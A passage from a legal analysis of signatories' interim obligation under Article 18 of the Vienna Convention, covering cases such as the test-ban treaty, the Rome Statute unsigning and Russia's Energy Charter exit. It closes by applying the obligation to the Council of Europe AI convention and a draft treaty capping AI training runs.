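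Under the core-provisions test, even one nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, because the treaty exists to ban them. Under the narrow test, the United States could have exploded a device and still complied fully from the day the treaty entered into force. Other states would have lost something if the United States had used the time before then to run a long series of nuclear tests and kept the results, or if rivals had responded with tests of their own. Jonas and Saunders write that one could reasonably believe the United States free to conduct one test, or ten, without defeating the treaty. Ten seems much harder to defend than one, at least if the government hurried to finish them before the ban applied. Such haste would also be good evidence of bad faith, whereas a single test to investigate a fault in an old warhead would not.

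The United States could frustrate the treaty more effectively, and plainly lawfully, by not ratifying it. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, including the United States, have ratified it. Since a signatory has no duty to ratify, the Senate could keep the treaty from taking effect without breaching Article 18, although a single underground explosion might have breached it.

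In 1995 the United States signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which prohibits the death penalty for crimes committed before age eighteen. Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. Some American states continued to allow such executions, and William Schabas and other commentators argued that carrying them out violated the Convention's object and purpose.

Under the core-provisions test, they are right if the ban on executing juvenile offenders is one of the treaty's core provisions. The ban is one rule in a convention that covers most of a child's life, but it concerns the most severe punishment a government can impose on a young offender. Supporters of the test need a way to decide which provisions are core, and the wording of Article 18 does not provide one.

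Bradley's test gives the opposite result. American executions did not make it harder for any other country to protect children, and the United States could have stopped them on the day it ratified. One objection is that an execution cannot be undone. Bradley answers that the people executed would never have been covered, because the United States was not yet a party when they died, and that the treaty protects a class of people rather than particular individuals. His answer follows from his premises, but it also shows that his test does little to protect the people a human rights treaty is written for, who may be harmed before their government ratifies it.

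A test of intention would probably not have helped them either. The executions continued a practice older than the American signature, and state officials were applying their own criminal law, with no evident thought of the Convention. If a state had lowered its minimum age for execution after 1995 to defy the treaty, Klabbers's test might have covered it. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005, in *Roper v. Simmons*, under the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. It mentioned that every country except the United States and Somalia had ratified the Convention, but it did not rely on the American signature.

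Dworkin (2002) reports in *The United States and the International Criminal Court* that Washington named Marisa Lino as its negotiator for non-surrender agreements on 6 May 2002, the day it notified the United Nations that it was "unsigning" the Rome Statute. The first agreements followed in August, when the United States no longer had an interim obligation under Article 18. These dates do not support Rydberg's claim that the United States was in breach of Article 18 until it "unsigned" because it had sought the agreements while still a signatory.

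The other governments did have obligations. Romania had already ratified the Statute, so after 1 July 2002 it had to perform the treaty itself, which requires parties to cooperate with the court. Israel had signed but not ratified, so Article 18 applied. Bradley cites works that found the agreements contrary to the Statute's object and purpose, including a June 2003 joint opinion by James Crawford, Philippe Sands and Ralph Wilde. But Crawford did not object to the notice itself. He told Dworkin that the United States was entitled to say it would not be a party, and that a formal announcement was probably appropriate given its intentions.

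A signatory that made such a promise would fail the core-provisions test, because the court cannot hold trials unless states surrender suspects. It has no police and cannot try people in their absence.

Under the narrow test, the agreements come closer to a breach than the conduct in the other two disputes. A state can stop executing people on the day it ratifies a treaty, but a promise to the United States would still bind it after it joined the court. Bradley concedes that the agreements arguably impair the benefits of the Statute, if those benefits include equal exposure to prosecution.

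The best defence of the agreements is Article 98 of the Statute, on which the Americans based them. Annalisa Ciampi, an international lawyer whom Dworkin interviewed, found nothing in the article's wording that limited it to agreements that already existed. A promise covering only soldiers and officials on duty would therefore be hard to condemn, but the American draft applied the exception much more broadly, to every national.

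Intention is easier to establish here than in the other disputes, because American officials said openly that they wanted to keep their people out of the court's reach. The signatory on the other side could reply that it only wanted American aid, not to harm the court. That excuse is weak under Klabbers's test, because the agreement's only function was to block surrenders.

### The constitutional objection to a broad duty

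Bradley's case for the narrow test rests partly on the American constitution, under which a president needs the Senate's consent to make a treaty but not to sign one. If signing a treaty brought its core provisions into effect, a president could commit the country to them, possibly for decades, without the Senate ever having seen the treaty. Alexander Hamilton argued in the *Federalist Papers* that it would be "utterly unsafe and improper" to give the whole treaty power to an elected official with a four-year term.

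Presidents make some binding agreements on their own authority, but these are a small minority of executive agreements, about 5.5 percent from 1946 to 1972. Most scholars think they must fall within a power the president already has, such as recognising foreign governments or commanding the armed forces. A president could not abolish the death penalty in the states by executive agreement, and Bradley argues that a president should not be able to do it by signing a treaty either.

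The constitutional objection is serious for juvenile executions and for surrenders to the International Criminal Court, but slight for nuclear tests. As commander-in-chief, a president can probably promise not to test nuclear weapons, at least while in office and if Congress has not directed otherwise. Ronald Reagan did something similar with SALT II, an arms treaty that Jimmy Carter had signed. He refused to ratify it but said that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. A president can also decide not to negotiate non-surrender agreements. Surrendering a suspect without Congress or the Senate is harder to justify, because the Supreme Court held in 1936 that extradition requires a treaty or a statute.

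Michael Glennon argued in 1990 that because the president may sign treaties, and international law attaches a duty to signature, the president could infer the authority to carry out that duty. Bradley replies that a change in customary law cannot enlarge the president's powers under the constitution. If custom began to treat signature as full consent, presidents would have to seek the Senate's approval before signing, and would not gain the right to ratify treaties alone. Bradley's reply seems right, especially as the interim obligation developed long after the constitution was written.

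The duty can also be seen as a protection for legislatures. Jonas and Saunders argue that its purpose is to preserve the situation as it stood at signature, so that a legislature can review a treaty before anyone changes that situation. On this view the Senate benefits because neither the president nor a foreign government may undermine the treaty while senators are considering it. The argument works best when a president submits a treaty promptly. It is much weaker for the children's rights convention and the Rome Statute, which no president submitted, and for the test-ban treaty after the Senate voted it down.

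A president can end the duty by giving notice, as Bush did in 2002. Bradley does not think this solves the constitutional problem, because the president would then both create and cancel international obligations without the Senate. He suspects this is one reason the executive branch has been content to call Article 18 customary law.

In a footnote, Bradley largely concedes the most damaging reply, that international law may hold the United States to an obligation even when the president had no constitutional authority to accept it. Such an obligation would have no force in American courts. A broad reading of Article 18 is awkward for the Senate, but that does not oblige other governments to read it narrowly. The text and the drafting history are better reasons for a narrow reading.

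Attaching heavy duties to signature would also have a practical drawback, because cautious governments would sign fewer treaties or disown their signatures sooner. Bradley thinks exaggerated claims about the interim obligation may have helped push the Bush administration into its notice of May 2002, even though, on his reading, the signature required very little of it. He suggests that a president could avoid this risk by declaring, when signing a treaty, that the United States will not consider itself bound by any of the treaty's obligations until it ratifies.

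## How a signatory releases itself

A signatory can end its interim obligation at any time by making clear, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, that it does not intend to become a party. It needs neither a reason nor anyone's consent. The article does not prescribe a form for doing this, and governments have tried several.

### Making the intention clear

At the conference that adopted the Convention, the French delegation suggested that the most obvious way for a state to show it would not join a treaty was to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. According to Rydberg, critics found this unworkable because a breach would then end the duty it violated, so no state could ever be in breach and Article 18 would be superfluous.

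*Treaty Signature* (Bradley, 2011) quotes the commentator Mark Villiger, who thinks a signatory can show its intention not to ratify through conduct as well as an express statement. Rydberg would accept only conduct that was open, public and unambiguous, and little conduct seems likely to meet that test without a statement to explain it. For example, when Congress barred spending on the International Criminal Court in November 2001, it showed what Congress wanted, but the choice not to ratify belonged to the president.

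A statement is safer. Rydberg reasons that a state should disown its signature formally and in public, much as it signed. She recommends a letter to the depositary, who passes it on to the other states. The interim obligation ends on the day the depositary receives the letter, even if other governments learn of it later. If a treaty has only a few signatories, a state can write to each of them instead.

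This is good advice but probably not legally required. Article 18 requires only that the intention be clear, and Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought "a simple but formal announcement" would be enough. A president who says publicly and without qualification that the country will never join a treaty has arguably met that standard without writing to the depositary.

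Swaine reports that some international lawyers seemed to think in 2002 that unsigning was impossible. They were right in one sense, since Bradley finds nothing in the Vienna Convention or in state practice that would allow a government to remove its signature. Because the signature remains, a notice is also fairly easy to reverse. A state that changes its mind can still ratify the treaty, or accede to it if accession is open. Whether a state can revive its interim obligation by withdrawing the notice without ratifying is less certain. A second letter would presumably be enough, but the Obama administration, the obvious candidate to send one, never did.

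### Withdrawal, rejection and neglect

Like unsigning, withdrawal by a party does not require the consent of other governments. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) distinguishes withdrawal from breach because a withdrawing state acts publicly and follows the treaty's own rules. Withdrawal ends the state's future obligations but does not excuse earlier violations. The same should be true of unsigning, so a signatory that had already defeated a treaty's purpose could not escape responsibility by unsigning it.

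A signatory's notice takes effect at once, whereas a party usually has to wait before its exit takes effect and can use that time to reconsider. South Africa notified the United Nations in October 2016 that it was leaving the Rome Statute, then revoked the notice in March 2017. The Gambia gave notice in November 2016 and rescinded it three months later. Both countries changed course before their exits took effect, so neither stopped being a party.

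A legislature's vote against a treaty does not by itself release the state, since the executive speaks for the state abroad. Rydberg describes how Swiss law requires the government to stop applying a treaty provisionally if it has not put the treaty before parliament within six months. Missing that deadline does not undo the signature, because Switzerland may still want to join. But when the Swiss parliament rejected a bilateral treaty, the government had to tell the other state that provisional application was over and that Switzerland could not become a party. This message, sent because of the vote, released Switzerland. By contrast, after the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, the Clinton administration kept the signature in effect.

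Signed treaties are most often neglected, which leaves everyone unsure whether the signatory's duty has ended. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of foreign relations law says that the duty also ends if the treaty's entry into force will be unduly delayed, but Article 18 gives signatories no such release. Other governments therefore cannot point to a date on which neglect ended the duty.

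### Repudiation without a notice

American presidents have often repudiated treaties without writing to a depositary. The clearest case is SALT II, the arms treaty that Jimmy Carter signed with the Soviet Union in 1979. In 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that "we consider SALT II dead and have so informed the Soviets." The Soviet Union was the only other signatory, so the United States didn't need to tell any other state. Ronald Reagan's policy of not undercutting the treaty continued until 1986, but only as a political choice.

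Reagan was just as blunt about Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war that Carter had also signed. In January 1987 he told the Senate that it was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed", that reservations could not fix it and that he would not submit it. His message was formal, public and final, but he sent it to the Senate, not to the other signatories. Bradley cites commentators who were still arguing in 2001 and 2002 that Carter's signature bound the United States, in one case when assessing the use of cluster bombs over Kosovo. Their case was weak, because Reagan could hardly have made his intention clearer. A letter to the depositary would have weakened their case further.

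George W. Bush's administration treated the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty the United States had signed in 1998, in a similar way. Opponents of the protocol wanted the administration to send a notice like the one on the Rome Statute. Eight days after the Rome Statute notice, Paula Dobriansky, an under secretary of state, replied that Kyoto was "fatally flawed", that the United States would not participate and that the administration had made its position "clear and unambiguous". She did not explain why the administration would not tell the Secretary-General the same thing. Bradley suspects the reason was domestic politics, because a formal notice angers a treaty's supporters and encourages opponents of other treaties to demand one too. The vagueness had little legal consequence for the United States. A signatory that refuses to cut its emissions does not stop others from cutting theirs,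 and the protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States.

The test-ban treaty shows how a signatory's release can be left in doubt. In 2005 Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, told a senator in a written answer that the United States "will not become a party to it", wording very close to that of Article 18. But the United States had remained a member of the treaty's Preparatory Commission after the Senate's vote, and Rydberg thinks that taking part in a treaty's institutions can undercut a claim to have renounced it. In 2009 Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification, as though the United States had never renounced the treaty. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the United States was under the interim obligation between 2005 and 2009.

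A public statement can avoid this trouble if the government says plainly which duty it is ending. Russia did this for START II, an arms treaty with the United States. After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, Russia's foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself obliged not to deprive START II of its "object and goal". Rydberg counts this as a valid release.

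### Notices to the depositary

Other governments used the American letter of May 2002 as a model, and the United Nations list of signatures and ratifications reproduces three later notices on the Rome Statute. Israel sent one on 28 August 2002, the same month in which it promised not to surrender Americans to the court. It repeated all three of Bolton's points, including the request that the depositary show its intention in the status lists. Sudan followed in August 2008, almost eight years after signing, and left out the request. Russia sent its notice in November 2016, sixteen years after signing, and unlike the others it expressly invoked Article 18. The United Nations still counts all of them as signatories, with a footnote for each.

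These notices gave Sudan and Russia no protection from the court, because its jurisdiction did not depend on their signatures. Sudan sent its notice six weeks after the prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for its president, Omar al-Bashir, and the judges issued the warrant the following March. The court's authority came from the Security Council's referral of Darfur. Russia sent its notice two weeks after the prosecutor described the situation in Crimea as an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. In 2023 the judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, relying on Ukraine's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory.

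Donald Trump's first administration sent notices on two other treaties. In January 2017 it told the other signatories of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country trade agreement, that the United States would not become a party. The agreement could take effect only if countries with 85 percent of the group's economic output ratified it, which was impossible without the United States. The remaining eleven had to negotiate a replacement, which took effect at the end of 2018.

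Kobayashi, in *Revisiting the Legal Nature of “Un-signing” an Unratified Treaty*, argues that the United States remained an original signatory of the partnership despite its notice. This correctly describes the record, for the same reason that the United Nations still lists the United States under the Rome Statute, but it would be wrong if it meant that the interim obligation continued. Kobayashi also argues that the American departure was not the "undue delay" that would have freed the countries that had already ratified. On that view, the United States could leave at once, while the states that had shown the most support by ratifying still had a duty to the agreement after it had become unworkable.

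The notice on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, had much less effect than the one on the trade agreement. In July 2019 the administration sent the Secretary-General the 2002 wording with the treaty and date changed. The Arms Trade Treaty had already been in force for more than four years, and it continued without the United States. The two notices were legally much alike, but only the trade agreement had needed American ratification to take effect.

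### Russia and the Energy Charter Treaty

Russia had a much harder time leaving the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in the energy sector, because it had applied the treaty provisionally. Under Article 45, a signatory agrees to do this as far as its constitution, laws and regulations allow. Russia signed in December 1994 and never ratified the treaty.

On 20 August 2009 Russia told the depositary that it did not intend to ratify. According to *Ending International Investment Agreements* (Voon and Mitchell, 2018), provisional application ended sixty days later, but investments made before then kept the treaty's protection, including the right to take Russia to arbitration, for another twenty years, until October 2029. Signatories could opt out of this survival clause, but Russia had not done so.

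Russia also remained liable for what it had done before the notice. The former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company, claimed that Russia had unlawfully expropriated their investment. The tribunal first had to decide whether a state that had never ratified the treaty had agreed to arbitration. Russia argued that each article applied provisionally only if it was consistent with Russian law, and that the article on arbitration was not. The tribunal decided that Russian law only had to allow provisional application in general, which it did. It added that Russian law permitted this kind of arbitration anyway. In 2014 it awarded the shareholders more than $50 billion.

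A district court in The Hague quashed the awards in 2016. It accepted Russia's article-by-article approach and found that under Russian law only Russian courts could hear such a dispute. An appeal court reinstated the awards in 2020. In November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's argument that it had no arbitration agreement with the shareholders, according to Jenner & Block's *The Yukos Saga Continues*. In October 2025 it dismissed Russia's last appeal and called the ruling "a definitive end" to the dispute, AP (2025) reported. By then the awards had passed $65 billion with interest, according to The Jerusalem Post. The shareholders are now trying to collect, and English courts have refused Russia immunity from the enforcement proceedings in England, according to the High Court of England and Wales' *Hulley v Russia* (2026).

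The Yukos claims concerned events before 2009, so they did not depend on the survival clause. Russia's notice did not end them, just as withdrawing from a treaty does not end a party's responsibility for past violations. The clause matters for newer disputes, in which someone who invested before October 2009 complains of something Russia did later.

The Energy Charter organisation's record, *Russian Federation*, shows that Russia wrote again on 17 April 2018 to confirm that it did not want to be considered a signatory. Rydberg finds it unclear whether the interim obligation had continued during the nine years between the letters. It probably had not, since Russia had already said in 2009 that it would not ratify. Rydberg points out that the list of signatories no longer includes Russia or Australia, which also ended provisional application. Australia tried to be more thorough. According to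 the Dutch government's *The Energy Charter Treaty*, it declared that after sixty days it would not consider itself bound "provisionally or in any other manner", with effect from 13 December 2021, but it did not mention Article 18.

Negotiators who want a signatory's commitments to outlast a change of government can therefore get much more from provisional application and a survival clause than from the interim obligation. But it is hard to persuade governments to accept those terms, particularly now that they have seen how much Russia was ordered to pay in the Yukos arbitrations.

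### The exit gap

Swaine (2003), in *Unsigning*, saw the American notice as evidence of a general weakness in treaty law. Other states care about a signature, he argues, partly because a government can sign a treaty it never means to ratify and use its position to influence the text or how it is put into practice. The states that do join then have to accept the results. A signatory could also undermine the treaty while others are still ratifying it.

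The interim obligation partly addresses these problems by giving other states some assurance while they wait, but Swaine thinks it is too weak to solve them. Strengthening it would worsen another problem. A signatory can drop its obligation immediately, whereas a state that has ratified must serve the treaty's notice period, a difference Swaine calls the exit gap. If signatories had substantial duties, their freedom to drop them immediately would destabilise the treaty, and the states that had committed themselves most fully would take the longest to leave.

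For the Rome Statute the gap is one year, as the dates in the United Nations list show:

| State | Position when it gave notice | Date of notice | Date of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signatory | 6 May 2002 | Same day |
| Israel | Signatory | 28 August 2002 | Same day |
| Sudan | Signatory | 26 August 2008 | Same day |
| Burundi | Party | 27 October 2016 | 27 October 2017 |
| Russia | Signatory | 30 November 2016 | Same day |
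| Philippines | Party | 17 March 2018 | 17 March 2019 |

Burundi, a party to the Rome Statute, gave notice a month before Russia, a signatory, but was released eleven months after Russia. But Burundi had far more duties to be released from, since a party's full duties continue through the notice period. On a narrow reading of the interim obligation, the gap is long but not very important. It would matter more if signatories had heavier duties, or if a state could do serious damage within the notice period, as it might under an agreement that limits training runs.

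Swaine proposes narrowing the gap while still allowing states to unsign. The most direct way would be to delay a signatory's release by the notice period for parties. The United States would then have remained under the interim obligation until 6 May 2003. It began signing non-surrender agreements in August 2002, so critics could have argued that it was violating a duty it still had. Instead, they had to direct that argument at the governments that signed the agreements with it.

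Article 18 ends the duty at once, so negotiators would have to write such a delay into each treaty. States sometimes agree to one, as they did in the Energy Charter Treaty, though its sixty-day delay applied to provisional application. An extra year of the duty would also add little, since no court has ever found that a state violated it. Cautious governments might respond by not signing, and the rule would not bind a government that helped draft a treaty but never signed it.

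Bradley suggests other ways to deal with insincere signatures. A treaty can require particular states to ratify before it takes effect, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, along with forty others. This protects the other states from being bound while a major power stays out, but it gives each named state a veto, which is how the test-ban treaty stalled. Bradley also proposes a time limit on the legal effect of a signature, so that other governments stop relying on old ones. That would clear up cases of neglect without slowing down a state that wants to leave. He expects reputation to help too, since the signature of a government that keeps signing treaties without ratifying them should count for less in later negotiations.

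### Who may unsign for the United States

The American constitution does not mention unsigning, and Congress raised almost no objection when the Bush administration unsigned the Rome Statute in 2002. *Can the President “Unsign” a Treaty?* (McLaurin, 2006) argues that a president should need the support of at least a majority of the Senate. McLaurin worries that a president could otherwise abandon many earlier commitments alone, and that other countries might follow the example. David Scott had concluded in 2002 that a president could unsign a treaty without the Senate.

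Scott's argument is stronger. A president does not need the Senate's permission to sign a treaty, and senators cannot force a president to ratify one. If they could block an unsigning, they would preserve only the interim obligation, which a president created without them. McLaurin's rule is a little more attractive when a treaty is already before the Senate, because a notice of unsigning then pre-empts senators who are considering it. But they could still consent, and a later president could still ratify.

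It is harder to say who can take the United States out of a treaty the Senate has approved. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In the nineteenth century, the consensus was that Congress had to be involved. That consensus broke down early in the twentieth century, and presidents have since ended dozens of treaties, almost always on their own.

The Supreme Court did not settle the matter in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Jimmy Carter had announced in December 1978 that he would end a defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district court held that Carter needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, but an appeals court ruled for the president. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without hearing argument, and no single reason had majority support. Four justices considered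 it a political question that courts should not decide. Lewis Powell thought the case premature because Congress as a body had not confronted the president. Only William Brennan wrote that Carter had the power, and he relied on the president's authority to recognise foreign governments.

Harold Koh, the former State Department legal adviser, thinks lawyers have read far too much into this case. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (Koh, 2018) proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement should require about as much participation by Congress as joining it did. A president could end an agreement that an earlier president had lawfully made alone, but could not leave a Senate-approved treaty without involving Congress. The principle would let a president unsign a treaty that had been signed but not ratified without involving Congress, if it were applied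 to signatures.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992. The withdrawal tests Koh's principle, and *Signed with Advice and Consent, Withdrawn Without* (Levine, 2026) describes the renewed dispute over whether the president can withdraw alone. The facts are less favourable to the president than in *Goldwater*. The climate convention has nearly two hundred parties, whereas the Taiwan treaty had two, and leaving it does not involve recognising a foreign government. Koh also argues that the Supreme Court has since narrowed the political question doctrine, so a court could now reach the merits.

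The president's best argument is that Congress has for decades mostly let presidents end treaties. Judges often give weight to such practice when the constitution's text does not settle a question. Congress can protect a treaty more reliably by legislating in advance, as it did in 2023 by barring presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It had passed no such law for the climate convention.

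Other governments are unlikely to wait for an American court, because they generally accept that the president speaks for the United States. Under the convention, a withdrawal takes effect a year after the depositary receives notice. A later president who wanted to rejoin would have to determine whether the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid or the treaty needs another two-thirds vote.

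## What signing an AI treaty would forbid

A state that signed a treaty on AI could release itself from the obligations that came with signing by sending a short letter, as the United States did with the Rome Statute. The letter's effect would depend on what signing had forbidden. The United States has signed one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and signing it forbids very little. Signing a treaty that capped training runs would forbid more, though probably not every run above the cap.

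### Drafting the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that has promoted human rights since 1949. It began work on an AI treaty in 2019, and a committee negotiated the text from 2022. According to the Council of Europe, the United States took part as an observer state, along with Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See. The EU and six other non-members, including Israel, also joined the talks, but China did not.

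The main dispute was over private companies, which build nearly all of the most capable AI models. According to press reports from the talks, the United States wanted to leave companies out unless a state chose to include them, while the European Commission wanted the treaty to cover them. Under the American approach, the convention would have automatically covered a company only when it worked for a public authority. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December, after a second reading, was still provisional in every article, with one more reading to go.

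Article 3 of the Council of Europe's (2024) AI convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius, requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A party must also "address risks and impacts" from AI use by all other companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

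Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported that the treaty did not explicitly cover the private sector. That is slightly too harsh, because a party that did nothing about companies would breach Article 3, but it is hard to say how much a party has to do.

If the press reports were right, the American delegates got much of what they wanted, and this time their government signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, although it could have waited. Unlike the Rome Statute, the AI convention has no closing date for signature, so non-member states that helped to draft it may sign at any time, as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU should join. A state that did not help, such as China, has to wait until the convention is in force and can then join only if every party consents to inviting it.

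### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU provided the first on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once both conditions are met, three months must pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if four more governments ratified in December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

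As of 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed twenty states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified the treaty so far. No EU country had signed in its own name, so the three required ratifications will probably have to come from the fifteen Council of Europe members that had, such as Britain, Norway and Ukraine.

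The database shows nothing for the United States after its signature in September 2024: no ratification, no declaration about private companies and no notice that the country does not intend to become a party. The list is not the depositary's own, so it could miss a very recent notice. But the depositary, the Council's Secretary General, must tell all the states concerned about any communication relating to the convention, so a notice would soon become known.

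On 28 September 2026, President Trump's administration notified the Council of Europe that the United States was leaving the Council's anti-corruption group, in which it had taken part since 2000. *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (Lee, 2026) reports that only Russia and Belarus had left the group before. Almost four weeks later, the Dutch list showed no similar notice on the AI convention. The administration has probably not bothered to disown a treaty that is not in force and requires almost nothing of the United States, though it may see some value in the signature.

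The United States is therefore still a signatory with an interim obligation. The EU has gone further and consented to be bound, so it falls under the equivalent of limb (b) for international organisations. The Council already calls the EU a party on its website, although strictly the convention has no parties until it enters into force.

### What the convention asks of a signatory

Lawyers usually have to infer a treaty's object and purpose. In this convention, Article 1 is titled "Object and purpose" and states the aim of making activities involving AI systems "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". An explicit purpose should make the interim obligation easier to apply, but this one is so broad that hardly any single act could defeat it.

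The duties that follow are loose. Most of them require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures on a subject such as transparency, equality or privacy, so a state with adequate laws may not have to do anything new. A party must take measures on reliability only "as appropriate". It must provide remedies for human rights violations, but only as far as its other international obligations already require them. It must also consider banning certain uses of AI, but does not have to ban any.

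Much of frontier AI also falls outside the convention. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier training run develops a system that nobody can use yet, so the convention would not normally apply to the run, however large.

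Suppose an American agency used an AI system to reject disability claims, without telling applicants how the system worked or letting them complain. If the articles on remedies are core provisions, the agency's conduct might breach the interim obligation under the broadest test. It would not be a breach under Bradley's narrow test, because the agency could change its procedures on the day the United States ratified. It would not be a breach under Klabbers's test of manifest intent either, if the agency only wanted to save money.

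A law against regulating AI would challenge the convention more directly. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop the American states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision. Even if it had become law, it probably would not have been a breach, because Congress could have repealed it later and the federal government could have taken the measures that the convention requires.

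A signatory would come closer to a breach if it made a promise it could not take back. For example, the United States might agree in a trade treaty never to require AI companies to assess the risks of their products. Like the agreements not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, that promise would remain binding after the United States ratified the AI treaty. Even then, the government could argue that it was dealing with the risks by "other appropriate measures".

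Critics noticed the convention's looseness as soon as governments signed it. Computer Weekly cites lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, who pointed out that it has no strict enforcement criteria, and an analyst, Nick Reiners, who thought it was not especially binding because it is opt-in. Every treaty is opt-in, so a stronger objection is that a state that joins this one still decides for itself most of what it owes. If a party can comply in so many ways, a signatory can hardly do anything that would make compliance impossible.

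### What an unsigning letter would change

The Secretary of State could send the Council of Europe the three sentences that Bolton sent to Kofi Annan, with the names changed, and the interim obligation would end that day. A party that denounced the convention would have to wait between three and four months, compared with one year under the Rome Statute. The difference between how quickly a signatory and a party can leave is therefore much smaller, and it matters less because the signatory has so little to be released from.

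The letter would not affect American duties under other treaties. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and an agency that used AI to discriminate would still have to answer for it under that treaty. The letter also would not stop the convention from entering into force, because the convention does not require any particular state to ratify.

American companies would gain nothing in Europe if the United States unsigned the convention. When the EU ratified it, it declared that it would meet its obligations on private companies through its AI Act, which applies to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. An American developer with European customers has to comply with that law whether or not the United States has signed the convention. Similarly, the 2002 notice on the Rome Statute did not remove Americans from the International Criminal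 Court's jurisdiction.

The letter's remaining effect is mostly symbolic. Other governments would take it as a sign that the United States did not want international rules on AI. A later president could still reverse the letter by ratifying the treaty.

### A draft with a ceiling on training

No government has yet proposed a treaty that limits training runs. The most detailed text comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2026) contains fifteen articles with commentary. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The researchers admit that the political will for their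 agreement does not exist.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. Parties would have to prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller runs would not. Parties would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because this research would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the ceiling.

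The ceiling is low enough that, by Scher and colleagues' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin of safety because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. The technical body could change the numbers later.

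The agreement would regulate chips as well as FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used in 2025, would have to keep it in a facility known to the technical body. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Parties would have 120 days after the agreement entered into force to find their clusters above this limit and submit a register of them.

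### A large run between signature and ratification

Suppose a state signs this agreement and then, before ratifying it, completes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the ceiling. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would pass the ceiling in about fourteen hours and finish the run in about 58 days, which is often less time than a senate takes to consider a treaty.

The interim obligation restrains states, but in the United States a private company would normally carry out the run, and international law does not usually treat a company's conduct as its government's. A party to the agreement would have to stop companies from exceeding the ceiling, though before ratification the government might lack the legal power to do so. The case for a breach is much stronger if the government ordered or paid for the run, as the three variants below assume.

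| What the signatory does | Core provisions | Ability to comply or benefit | Bad faith or manifest intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model and can shut it down | Breach | Probably no breach | Depends on the reason for the run |
| Publishes the model's weights | Breach | Probably a breach, if nothing comparable is already public | Depends on the reason for publishing |
| Builds up undeclared chips | Breach, if it hides them to avoid declaring them | Probably a breach, if it hides them | Probably a breach, if it hides them |

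#### A model that the state can shut down

Under the core-provisions test, the run is a breach in every variant, because the ceiling is the agreement's central rule. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for a numerical cap, counts against this view. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990. In 1976 each government announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, which it would hardly have needed to do if its signature had already forbidden larger tests.

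The narrow test is whether the run undermines the parties' ability to comply with the agreement or benefit from it after ratification. The signatory can still comply, since it can stop training on the day the agreement binds it. It may also be able to keep the model, because the draft allows models that predate the agreement's entry into force to remain in use. The draft counts any further training of such a model as "post-training", which it limits to 10²³ FLOP. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required governments to scrap dozens of warships they already had.

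The other states might still lose something. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a hundredfold advantage in computation equals a little over four years of progress, and the agreement would restrict the research that might let other states catch up. The signatory would resemble the state in Bradley's example that builds up its arms before a percentage cut. This objection is strong only if the new model is well ahead of those the signatory's rivals already have.

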